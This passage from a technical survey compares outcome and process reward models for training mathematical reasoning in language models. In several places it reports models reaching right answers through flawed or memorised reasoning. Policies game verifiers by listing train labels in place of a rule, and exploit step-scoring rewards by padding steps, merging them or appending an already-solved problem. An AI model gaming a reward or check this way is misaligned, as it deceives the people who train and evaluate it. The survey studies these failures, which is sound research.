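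The starting point also mattered at least as much as the reward. When the team applied final-answer training to the fine-tuned model and used an ORM to choose the test answer, trace error was 3.7 per cent, about the same as with PRM training. Uesato and colleagues conclude that low trace error requires process feedback or a reward model that imitates it, but this holds only if human-written solutions count as process feedback. A narrower reading is that outcome training did little to teach a model sound reasoning or to damage sound reasoning it already had. Five rounds of imitation is light optimisation, so the experiment can't rule out that longer training would do more damage.

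### An outcome model that behaved like a process model

The few-shot model got 13.8 per cent of final answers wrong when trained against the ORM, compared with 16.6 per cent when trained against the answer key. This is odd, because the ORM only estimates whether an answer matches the key.

To see what the ORM had learned, the team compared its predictions on held-out solutions with two sets of labels. The predictions matched the outcome labels, which the ORM was trained to predict, on 77 per cent of steps, and the human step labels, which were not used in its training, on 85 per cent.

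Some of this is unavoidable. Suppose a solution has five good steps followed by a mistake and a wrong answer. All six steps get the outcome label "incorrect", but the first five get the step label "correct". An ORM that has read only three steps has no information about the later mistake, so its best prediction is "correct", which matches the step label. But the team found the same pattern on the final step alone, when the ORM has read the whole solution. They suspect that the ORM learned to recognise bad steps because this is easier to learn than working out the answer internally.

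This explains how an ORM can beat the answer key as a training signal. The key accepts every lucky solution, while an ORM that has learned to recognise bad steps gives many of them low scores. (The ORM rule was also choosier, since it kept one solution in 96, while the final-answer rule kept every correct one for the few-shot model.)

The two reward models also blur the contrast between outcome and process feedback. The ORM had outcome labels but behaved much like a process reward model. The PRM was partly an outcome model, because Uesato and colleagues had so few step labels that they started its training from the ORM's parameters. They warn that the ORM's resemblance to a process reward model may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

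### When an answer check favours sound reasoning

Developers of reasoning models have since adopted the cheapest option, which is to reward the final answer directly, with far more training than in 2022. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that this promotes sound reasoning even though nothing checks the steps. Let p be the share of responses with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. For a large group of responses, the average GRPO advantages are

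$$A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{unsound}} = \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. These follow from subtracting the mean reward, pα + (1 − p)β, from α and β. If α is larger than β, training makes sound reasoning more common.

If half the solutions are sound (p = 0.5), and sound solutions reach the right answer 90% of the time (α = 0.9) and unsound ones 30% (β = 0.3), the mean reward is 0.6 and its standard deviation σ is 0.49. Sound solutions have an average advantage of 0.61 and unsound ones −0.61. The average for unsound solutions is negative only because 70% of them reach a wrong answer. An unsound solution that reaches the right answer gets an advantage of 0.4 / 0.49 = 0.82, the same as a sound solution that does.

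β averages over every kind of unsound reasoning, so it can hide a single trick that always produces an accepted answer. If the policy finds such a trick, it gets an advantage of 0.82 every time, more than the 0.61 that sound reasoning gets on average, and training will make the trick more common. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail when a model's biases happen to lead to right answers.

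Their measurements partly support the optimistic view. They compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after training on answers, using an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning. On AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, the untrained model caught up if it had enough attempts and only the answer counted. When the reasoning also had to be sound, the trained model stayed ahead up to 1,024 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps. But after 180 steps, the policy was getting most of the easier problems right nearly every time, and a substantial fraction of those solutions still had flawed reasoning. Checking answers could then provide almost no further training signal on those problems.

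In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found less improvement. Before training, 20 to 40 per cent of the right answers from three models came from flawed solutions. When the researchers rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for right answers, its accuracy rose but the flawed share of right answers stayed near 30 per cent. This is compatible with the theorem, which concerns sound solutions as a share of all responses. If accuracy rises from 40 to 80 per cent and the flawed share stays at 30 per cent, sound solutions rise from 28 to 56 per cent of responses and flawed right answers rise from 12 to 24 per cent.

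Ding and colleagues also argue that flawed solutions are useful early in training, when the policy can't yet produce sound ones. A small trained model judges the reasoning, and the reward is 1 for a sound solution, 0 for a right answer with flawed reasoning and −1 for a wrong answer. In a group with one sound, two flawed and five wrong solutions, the mean reward is −0.5, so GRPO reinforces the flawed ones. With five sound, two flawed and one wrong, the mean is 0.5, so GRPO discourages them. This reward reduced the share of flawed solutions and raised AIME scores, but it relies on a learned scorer again, which makes mistakes.

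An answer check gives the wrong verdict on steps in failed solutions too. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in 1,000 solutions from an 8-billion-parameter model, 18.2 per cent of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong, and 49.9 per cent of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were correct.

By contrast, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that right answers with invalid reasoning are extremely rare on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, because there are so many possible answers that bad reasoning seldom produces the right one. Differences in how hard the problems are and how strict the judge is probably explain much of the disagreement.

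### Miracle Steps

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with an outcome reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. They then had people read its solutions to problems from four mathematics benchmarks, and sorted the flaws into six types. The most common was skipping a precondition, such as dividing by x without checking that x is not zero. Another was numerical coincidence, as when someone "simplifies" 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes.

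A Miracle Step is a jump from invalid working to a correct result. In one case, a model had to find every pair of functions satisfying an equation. It tried two pairs, reached a contradiction each time, and then wrote down the correct pair without deriving it. It checked this pair only for n = 1 and declared it the unique solution.

Luck is an unlikely explanation when the answer is a pair of functions. The team therefore made the model answer without working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83 per cent of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63 per cent of those with other flaws. The team suspect that the model had memorised many of these answers before reinforcement learning began, though they note that the evidence is only correlational. If they are right, a model can produce the right answer from memory even when there are too many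 possible answers to guess reliably.

Newer and larger models had the same problem less often. The team collected 32 questions that their own model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning, and gave them to the leading models of September 2025. Human annotators found flawed reasoning in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. The team chose questions that lend themselves to shortcuts, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary problems, and o4-mini's solutions were so brief that annotators sometimes struggled to judge them.

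The proposed fix is a Rubric Reward Model. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a ten-point marking scheme for each problem, and a 4-billion-parameter model learns to mark solutions against it. The smaller model reads all the working but returns a single score, so it is not strictly a process reward model (PRM). It detected flawed solutions better than an existing PRM, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed flaws and false alarms) of 0.69 against 0.38, but 17.6 per cent of the solutions with full marks were still flawed.

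Replacing the outcome reward with this score raised the share of AIME 2024 problems with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts from 26.7 to 62.6 per cent. Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50. Slips that don't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions became longer and more detailed.

The human labels show a much smaller change. People found flaws in 152 of 403 right answers from the outcome-trained model (38 per cent) and in 153 of 457 from the rubric-trained one (33 per cent). The rubric-trained model produced more sound solutions, 304 instead of 251, but no fewer flawed ones. Both results can be true, because a model can find one sound solution in 1,024 attempts without its typical solution being sound, and because the human labels count harmless slips as flaws as well as Miracle Steps. The count of Miracle Steps also leaves out solutions to which Gemini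 gave full marks, so it can't include flaws that the marking scheme misses.

The same labels help explain why estimates of how common the problem is vary so much. Across both models, people found flaws in the reasoning for 14 per cent of right answers on MATH-500, but 53 per cent on OlympiadBench, which is much harder.

### Reasoning that the answer does not depend on

If a model can recall an answer, its written reasoning may have little to do with how it reached that answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this by cutting the reasoning off after each token and measuring how likely the model was to give the same answer. If the answer is as likely after the first few words as after the full reasoning, the remaining words make no difference to it. They also removed the answer from the text and tested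 whether another model could work it out from the reasoning without seeing the question.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 puzzle tasks, using an answer check as the reward. In 19 tasks the answer came to depend less on the reasoning, and in 17 the reasoning became less informative to the other model. Where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points, presumably because the model couldn't do those tasks without working through them.

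Training on a few good worked solutions before reinforcement learning largely fixed this, which is consistent with DeepMind's finding that the starting point matters. Adding the two measures to the reward also worked, without reducing accuracy. A low trace error is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can write a flawless derivation that it did not use to produce its answer.

### Listing the trains

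Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a task where a program accepted wrong answers, unlike the cases above, where the answers were right. The model reads descriptions of several trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and has to find a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The program applies the rule to the trains and checks whether it gives the right labels.

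The shortcut is to return the labels: train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on. This list passes the check but contains no rule. Some responses disguised the list as a rule by stating that a train is eastbound if it has car 0_1, car 10_1, or any of several other named cars.

To catch answers that list trains by name instead of giving a general rule, the researchers ran each answer a second time on the same trains under new names. A rule such as "has a red car" still works, but a list of the old names no longer matches any train. Any answer that passes the original check and fails the renamed one counts as a shortcut.

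On 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 nano took the shortcut 368 times and GPT-5 took it 4 times. GPT-5 mini took it 83 times at its highest reasoning setting and never at its lowest. Most cases were on the harder tasks. On the hardest tier, GPT-5 nano found a real rule for only 3 per cent of tasks and took the shortcut on 74 per cent. Eight models that the team believes had no training on verifiable rewards never took it. The comparison between models suggests that such training causes the shortcut, but does not establish it. Two of the three Olmo models, which did have such training, never took the shortcut either, and the team had to assume how OpenAI trained its models.

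Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, one with the original check and one with the renamed check. In the run trained with the original check, both checks gave similar rewards until about step 250. After that, the reward from the original check kept rising while the reward from the renamed check levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. In the run trained with the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero. This is over-optimisation much as Gao and colleagues described it, except that true reward stalled instead of falling and the proxy was a program with no learned parts. The evidence comes from one run of each kind, on one family of puzzles.

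The stricter check is also an outcome reward, so it doesn't depend on the reasoning and needs no step labels. It also takes almost no compute. A rule that listed each eastbound train by the colours and lengths of its cars would still pass after the renaming, so the check can be gamed. But it removed the shortcut that the policy had actually found, which no answer key for the original trains could do.

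### When checking the result is enough

Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success is available, and process feedback otherwise. The train checker was reliable because it never misread a label, but it was incomplete because it tested only the trains in the prompt, and developers wanted a rule that would work for other trains too. When another test of the result can close a gap like this, adding it is likely to take less work than judging the steps.

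Completeness also depends on how people will use the response. An engineer who wants a chip layout that uses little power can measure the power, and doesn't need to know how the program arrived at the design. A student needs the working as well as the answer, as does anyone deciding whether to trust an answer they can't check. When the DeepMind team let models decline the 30 per cent of problems with the lowest reward-model scores, final-answer errors fell about fivefold for fine-tuned models but only threefold for the few-shot model trained on final answers. The team suggests that sound steps help a reward model identify reliable answers.

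An answer check is weakest when there are few possible answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* makes this point with models that judge which of two responses is better, where a random guess is right half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro combined a correct verdict with a flawed critique in 26 per cent of cases, and a 7-billion-parameter judge did so in 44 per cent. Training such a judge on its verdicts alone would often reward bad reasoning.

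Mathematics is probably a favourable case for outcome rewards, because a wrong step usually makes the right answer less likely. Uesato and colleagues point out that this doesn't hold in every domain. An assistant trained to maximise its users' overall satisfaction could do so by steering them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rated each action on its own merits, an action would earn no extra reward for the changes in preferences it later caused. This argument about incentives can't be tested with word problems.

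## What step-by-step labels cost and what they buy

On grade-school word problems, the process reward model (PRM) that Uesato and colleagues trained on 9,856 step labels was no better at picking right answers than their outcome reward model (ORM). In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI repeated the comparison with about 80 times as many labels, a stronger language model and harder problems from the MATH dataset of competition mathematics, and the PRM clearly outperformed the ORM.

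### PRM800K

A GPT-4 model wrote the solutions, one step per line. Human labellers marked each step as positive (correct and reasonable), negative (incorrect or unreasonable) or neutral (subtly misleading, or valid but a poor idea). The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

The PRM learned only from the steps up to the first mistake. If a solution is correct, every step is right, so the step labels add nothing to the outcome label. If it is wrong, they add only the location of the first mistake.

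Because labels were expensive, the team looked for solutions to show people that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these, whereas labels on obvious errors would improve it little. The team retrained the PRM several times as new labels arrived.

For the main test, the generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems. The PRM estimated the probability that each step was correct, and a solution's score was the product of these probabilities. The PRM's top-scoring solution had the right answer on 78.2 per cent of problems, against 72.4 per cent for the ORM's and 69.6 per cent for a majority vote. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions sampled. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that matching the gain over outcome supervision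 by other means would take about eight times as much training compute.

However, the two reward models had different training data. The ORM learned from 100 random solutions per problem, a set about ten times larger than the PRM's, whose solutions were carefully selected. The team therefore ran a smaller, controlled comparison, using the large PRM in place of human labellers, much as Gao and colleagues had used a reward model to judge outputs. They trained three kinds of small reward model on the same solutions. The first learned from the large PRM's labels for each step, the second from its label for the whole solution, and the third from the answer key.

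Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. But the large PRM's labels for whole solutions also worked better than the answer key, because they rejected many solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning. Some of the advantage of step labels over an answer key therefore comes from filtering out such solutions, which a better outcome label can also do, and the rest comes from identifying where the mistake is.

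In the same set-up, choosing convincing wrong solutions to label made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random. On 234 recent questions from American exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, the PRM chose the right answer 72.9 per cent of the time, against 63.8 per cent for the ORM and 61.3 per cent for a majority vote.

Lightman and colleagues did not train a policy against the PRM in any of these experiments, leaving that for later work. They tested only how well it chose among solutions that the generator would have written anyway, and they graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers. Picking the best of 1,860 samples corresponds to a KL divergence of about 6.5, whereas true reward collapsed at around 200 in the reinforcement learning runs of Wolf and colleagues. The 78.2 per cent is good evidence that the PRM was accurate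 on ordinary samples, but it gives little indication of whether a policy could learn to exploit the PRM's errors.

### Labels from continuations

Few developers can pay for 800,000 human judgements. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human labellers with a language model and an answer key. Its method, Monte Carlo labelling, cuts a solution off after the step to be labelled and has a model, called the completer, finish the solution eight times. The soft label is the share of these continuations that reach the right answer, which estimates the chance of success from that point. The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer and 0 if none do.

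The method replaces human labour with computation. Labelling a ten-step solution takes 80 completions. Math-Shepherd labelled about 440,000 solutions, which would take about 35 million completions if each had ten steps.

Labelling needs fewer completions if the aim is only to find the first mistake, which is all that PRM800K records. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how OmegaPRM, a later method, does this by binary search. It tests the middle of a wrong solution by sampling continuations from there. If any succeed, the search moves to the later half. Otherwise, it moves to the earlier half. Ten steps need at most four tests, or 32 completions. This relies on no continuation succeeding once the solution contains a mistake, which isn't always true.

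*AutoPSV* (2024) labels steps without generating completions. It trains an outcome model on whole solutions, applies it to partial ones, and labels a step as a mistake if the model's confidence drops sharply after it. The accuracy of the labels therefore depends on the outcome model. Developers can also score steps without step labels, using a log-ratio of two models' probabilities.

Monte Carlo labels produced useful reward models. On the 500 MATH problems, with 256 samples from a 67-billion-parameter model, a majority vote was right on 45.4 per cent, an ORM on 45.3 per cent and the Math-Shepherd PRM on 47.0 per cent. Unlike the OpenAI team, the Math-Shepherd team also trained policies. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model began at 28.6 per cent on MATH. PPO against an ORM raised this to 31.3 per cent, and PPO with a PRM score after every step raised it to 33.0 per cent. Process rewards therefore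 gave a modest gain in training, though the team measured it only by final answers.

### What a continuation label measures

Because a Monte Carlo label depends on the completer, it can be wrong in two ways. Suppose a step is valid, but the problem is so hard that the completer succeeds from there only 10 per cent of the time. All eight continuations fail with probability 0.9⁸, so the hard label marks the valid step as wrong 43 per cent of the time. If a step is wrong but the completer corrects the error 30 per cent of the time, at least one continuation succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7⁸, so the hard label marks the wrong step as correct 94 per cent of the time.

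More completions reduce only one of these errors. With 32 completions, the valid step gets the wrong label 3 per cent of the time, but the wrong step is almost always labelled valid.

*SCAN* (2025) lists this noise and the amount of computation required as the method's two main problems. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team measured the noise's effects in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). They trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on labels from different sources and ran two tests. The first was ProcessBench, a set of solutions where a model must find the first wrong step in each or conclude that there isn't one. Its F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones. The second was best-of-8 on seven mathematics benchmarks, graded by final answers.

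| Source of step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best error detection from the least data. Their advantage was largest on hard problems. On olympiad-level questions, the PRM trained on human labels scored 44.3, compared with 19.8 for the one trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels. On grade-school problems, however, the Monte Carlo version led 74.0 to 68.2. ProcessBench somewhat favours human labels, because its annotations record whether a step is correct, not whether a model could still succeed after it.

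Best-of-8 nearly reverses the ranking, and a plain majority vote, at 66.2 per cent, beats all four. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the grading. The policy often reaches right answers through flawed reasoning, and a PRM that correctly marks those solutions down loses points. They also found that several public PRMs gave their lowest step score to the final step, where the answer is, in more than 40 per cent of responses, a sign that these models had drifted close to being outcome reward models.

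To remedy this, the team kept a solution only when the Monte Carlo labels and the language-model judge agreed on where the first mistake was. Only about 40 per cent of the data passed this filter, but training on it worked about as well as training on all the judge's labels. Their final 7-billion-parameter PRM, built with this filter, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6 per cent on best-of-8.

They also compared a PRM and an ORM with 72 billion parameters each. The PRM scored 69.3 per cent on best-of-8 and the ORM 68.9, but on ProcessBench the PRM scored 78.3 and the ORM 38.9. So step labels may barely improve on a strong outcome model for picking right answers to mathematics problems, though they help a great deal with finding mistakes.

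### Checking steps in writing

A generative PRM writes out its reasons before giving each label, whereas an ordinary PRM just outputs a number. *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that a generative PRM therefore also identifies the error. Because it judges in text, developers can use more compute for judging and have a model check the same solution many times.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, made step labels without human annotators or reference answers by having a 32-billion-parameter model check each solution 16 times and taking a majority vote on every step. Eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems required about a million checks. They then trained 14-billion-parameter PRMs on one check per solution, picked at random from those that agreed with the vote on every step.

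The best of these PRMs scored 67.5 on ProcessBench. Training on single checks gave 63.9, and letting the checker see the reference answer gave 66.4. Rahman and colleagues found that seeing the answer biased the checker toward approving flawed steps in solutions with right answers and rejecting sound steps in solutions with wrong ones.

When the team labelled 788 steps by hand, their labels matched the majority vote on 89 per cent and single checks on 76 per cent. If the 16 checks made independent mistakes, the majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time. The checks must therefore share many of their mistakes, and extra votes won't remove these, just as ensembles of reward models don't remove shared errors. The 67.5 is also below the 73.5 that the Qwen team's filtered PRM scored with half as many parameters, though that PRM had answer keys and far more data. Labels made without answers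 look like a good substitute where no answer key exists, but not yet an improvement on using one.

The team then used the PRMs to train a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. Before training, the policy averaged 34.5 per cent on six benchmarks. Training with an answer check as the reward raised the average to 43.9 per cent, a PRM that gave only labels raised it to 44.1, and a PRM that wrote its reasons first raised it to 47.4. The reasons seem to matter more than the step labels. The PRM that wrote reasons beat the answer check on all six benchmarks, but by only one problem in 30 on each of the two AIME sets. The reward in these runs was the PRM's final verdict on the whole solution, so every token received the same advantage, as it would with an outcome reward.

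When the team put step scores into the reward, the policy found ways to exploit them:

- One reward gave 40 per cent of its weight to the share of steps that the PRM marked correct. The policy split simple operations into many small steps. A solution with one wrong step in four has a share of 0.75, but padding it to one wrong step in 20 raises the share to 0.95.
- Another divided each step's reward by the number of steps. The policy put its entire solution into a single step, which then earned the full reward.
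- Without strict rules on format, the policy appended an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The PRM graded that one and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real problems fell to nearly zero.

Using the majority vote directly as a reward failed too. After about 150 training steps, the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

Step labels did help in one scheme, which did not penalise correct steps in failed solutions or reward wrong steps in successful ones. It averaged 44.0 per cent on three benchmarks, against 41.1 per cent for the verdict alone. Without a penalty related to steps, however, it led to the same padding.

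### Why agents are harder

Monte Carlo labelling is poorly suited to agents, which are language models that act through tools, for example by running code or using websites. For a task of 50 actions, eight continuations after each action would mean 400 further runs and nearly 10,000 further actions to label one attempt.

Each of those runs must also start from the exact situation the action left behind. With a mathematics solution, the completer only has to read the text so far. But an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file can't return to an earlier situation unless developers can copy the whole environment.

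Chance adds more noise, since a website may be down on one run and working on the next. Suppose a good action raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6. With eight runs before the action and eight after, the standard error of the measured change is about 0.25, or 2.5 times the true change of 0.1. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 200 runs on each side.

Judging an action directly is also difficult. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that single actions, unlike steps in mathematics, aren't clearly right or wrong, so developers must estimate their correctness from the eventual outcome. *PRO-Step* makes a similar point about models that search for documents as they reason, where a checker has to judge both the reasoning and whether the retrieved passage supports it.

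Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, tried direct judgement anyway, for agents that analyse data by writing and running code. They began by testing three existing PRMs, with 14 to 72 billion parameters, and none beat a majority vote. The PRMs made two kinds of mistake:

- They missed silent errors, where the code runs but the result is wrong. One agent reported that it had drawn a 5.5-kilometre risk zone around proposed roads and saved the map. The file existed, but the zone wasn't on it. The PRM marked the step correct.
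- They punished useful exploration. Another agent guessed that a table had a column called "dataset", got an error message, and could then have looked up the real name. PRMs gave such steps low scores even in attempts that ended with the right answer.

The team's own model, DataPRM, has 4 billion parameters and can run code to inspect the data before it scores a step. It gives 1 for a correct step, 0 for a mistake that ruins the attempt and 0.5 for a mistake the agent can learn from and correct.

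Its training set has only about 7,000 examples. The team had an agent attempt each task four times and kept the attempts only if their final answers differed, since attempts that all agree are less useful for training a PRM. A language model then labelled the steps without needing continuations from any of them, using guidance on typical errors that human experts had checked. In 100 spot checks, its labels matched the experts' 86 per cent of the time.

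DABStep is a benchmark of data analysis questions. The table gives the percentage answered correctly when each method picks among 4 or 16 attempts by the same agent.

| Method | 4 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen mathematics PRM (7 billion) | 29.6 | 24.0 |
| Math-Shepherd PRM (7 billion) | 31.6 | 28.2 |
| GenPRM, a generative PRM (32 billion) | 32.7 | 34.2 |
| Majority vote | 34.7 | 38.0 |
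| The agent's own model as judge (235 billion) | 35.6 | 39.8 |
| DataPRM (4 billion) | 37.1 | 40.9 |

The first two rows show over-optimisation of a process reward, because accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew. DataPRM's accuracy kept rising. Its lead over the majority vote was smaller on ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks, where it solved 20 of 78 tasks and the majority vote solved 18.

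Qiu and colleagues emphasise access to the environment, but their ablation suggests that it wasn't the main cause of the gain. A version that only reasoned in text reached 38.9 per cent with 16 attempts. Running code raised this to 39.8, and adding the 0.5 score raised it to 40.9. Most of the gap between DataPRM and the mathematics PRMs presumably comes from training on data analysis. Inspection also uses more tokens. DataPRM used about 21,500 per verification, three times as many as GenPRM.

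In reinforcement learning, the team weighted the average step score and an outcome reward equally. The resulting policy beat one trained only on outcomes on two benchmarks, and it kept exploring after the other policy's behaviour had narrowed. An average of step scores is the same kind of reward that the *ScalePRM* policy exploited by padding, but the outcome reward probably provides some protection against this.

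An agent's mistakes in data analysis are also fairly low-risk, since files are easy to copy and a wrong column name does no harm. Scoring a correctable mistake at 0.5 makes less sense when the mistake is a payment to the wrong account.

### Could outcome labels do the same job?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, outcome labels contain enough information in principle. Most of the expense of step-by-step labels would then be unnecessary.

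Their argument starts with a fixed set of responses, each with only a total score. They assume that each total is the sum of hidden step rewards, and they fit a reward for every step so that the sums match the totals as closely as possible. Errors in the fitted rewards can cancel. If the reward for one step is too high and the reward for the next is too low by the same amount, the total is still right, but the fitted rewards could mislead a new policy that takes only one of the two steps.

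They show that this can't happen much if many different paths lead through the same situations. When several beginnings lead to one state and several endings follow it, an error in a beginning can't cancel against every ending, so the totals reveal it. The error in the estimated value of a new policy π is then at most of the order of

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where H is the number of steps, n the number of scored responses, |ℛ| the number of reward functions under consideration and δ the permitted chance of failure. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often π takes some action in some state and how often the policy that produced the data did so.

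C concerns single actions, not whole paths. Imagine 20 steps with two options each, where the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices. The data come from random choices, and the new policy always picks the better option. It picks each better option twice as often as random choice does, so C is 2, but it follows its complete path 2²⁰ times as often, or about a million. Earlier analyses of outcome rewards depended on the ratio for whole paths. When the analysis uses C instead, outcome labels are no harder to learn from than step labels, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps.

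Jia and colleagues also prove that maximising the advantage function of any policy leads to the same best policy as maximising the true reward, but maximising the chance of success, which Monte Carlo labels estimate, may not. Suppose the completer's chance of success is 0.1 after the first step of one route and 0.9 after the second, while on another route it is 0.6 after both steps. Adding up these chances gives 1.0 for the first route and 1.2 for the second, so training would favour the second route even though it succeeds less often. If the completer's chance at the start is 0.35, adding up the changes at each step, which are the advantages here, gives 0.55 and 0.25 and ranks the routes correctly.

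In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) reach a much less favourable conclusion about outcome rewards. They study a simplified language model in which each prompt has one correct response, which is N tokens long, with k options for each token. The outcome reward is 1 only if the complete response is correct, while the process reward indicates after every token whether the response is correct so far.

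A six-digit combination lock works the same way. Someone who can only test complete combinations may need a million tries, but 60 are enough if the lock clicks after each correct digit. In the theorems, the number of reward queries grows with kᴺ for outcome rewards in the worst case and with N × k for process rewards.

A good base model narrows the gap. If it already produces the right response with probability α, outcome training needs roughly 1/α queries, which is manageable when α is one in a hundred. But a model that gives each of 20 correct tokens a probability of 0.1 writes the full response once in 10²⁰ attempts. With a process reward, it needs about ten tries per token, or 200 in all. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in the worst case, no other algorithm using outcome rewards can avoid needing roughly 1/α queries. In a small simulation, process training raised the success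 rate on prompts that the base model almost never solved, while outcome training left it at about zero.

The two results make different assumptions about coverage. Jia and colleagues assume that the data already contain a better policy's actions reasonably often, and ask whether total scores are enough to learn from. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu ask what happens when the base model almost never writes the right response. Even a perfect outcome reward model wouldn't help in that case, because the policy would still have to produce a right response before it could be rewarded.

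The optimistic assumption fits language models poorly. A language model's state is all the text so far, so only one path leads to each state, and the last state contains the entire response. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of single actions is then essentially coverage of whole responses, which can be exponentially worse. Their theorem still holds, but its error bound may be very large. Step labels on the same fixed data wouldn't solve this problem. In the 2026 result, process rewards have an advantage because they are used during generation to steer the policy towards responses missing from the data.

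That result assumes a checker that never makes a mistake about a partial response, whereas the PRMs in this section make many. Monte Carlo labels are least useful where the theorem's guaranteed benefit is largest, because every step gets a label of 0 if the completer never reaches the right answer. Training a policy to do more than its base model already can therefore requires step labels from another source, such as human experts, a stronger model or an exact checker.

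## Process reward models that reward style: the Berkeley tests of 2026

A process reward model (PRM) can be good at picking solutions from a fixed set and still be a poor reward to train against, because a policy in training can write whatever scores well. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, most of them at Berkeley, tested this in *Reward Under Attack* (2026). They first edited existing solutions to see which changes moved the PRM scores, then trained small policies on those scores alone, with no answer check in the reward.

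### Three PRMs and two scoring rules

The team tested three open PRMs for mathematics. Two were the 1.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, which estimates the probability that the solution will succeed after each step. The third, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, is the filtered model that Zhang and colleagues built. It judges whether each step is correct.

Reinforcement learning needs one number per response. For Skywork, the Berkeley team used the score of the last step, which is the PRM's estimate given the whole solution. For Qwen, they used the lowest step score, because a single wrong step can ruin a solution. Zhang and colleagues multiply the step scores when they choose between solutions, so the minimum was the Berkeley team's own choice. A solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 gets 0.8 from the last-step rule, 0.3 from the minimum and 0.216 from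 the product. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) shows that such rules can select different solutions from the same step scores.

### Edits that keep or break the logic

The team took solutions from ProcessBench, the error-finding benchmark, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o change them in eight ways. Four of the edits change only the wording, and the other four break the logic by adding an unfounded assumption or by changing or removing the original question. GPT-4o then checked the edits, and people reviewed those that moved a score by more than 0.5. The table gives the average change in score for the two 7-billion-parameter PRMs.

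| Edit | Logic | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Kept | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Longer wording | Kept | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Shorter wording | Kept | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | Kept | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Different numbers in the question | Broken | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption in a step | Broken | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Unrelated question | Broken | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| No question | Broken | −0.07 | −0.20 |

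Rewording barely changed either PRM's score. But *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) later found that adding redundant steps raised the Qwen PRM's score by more than a tenth for 47.6 per cent of solutions.

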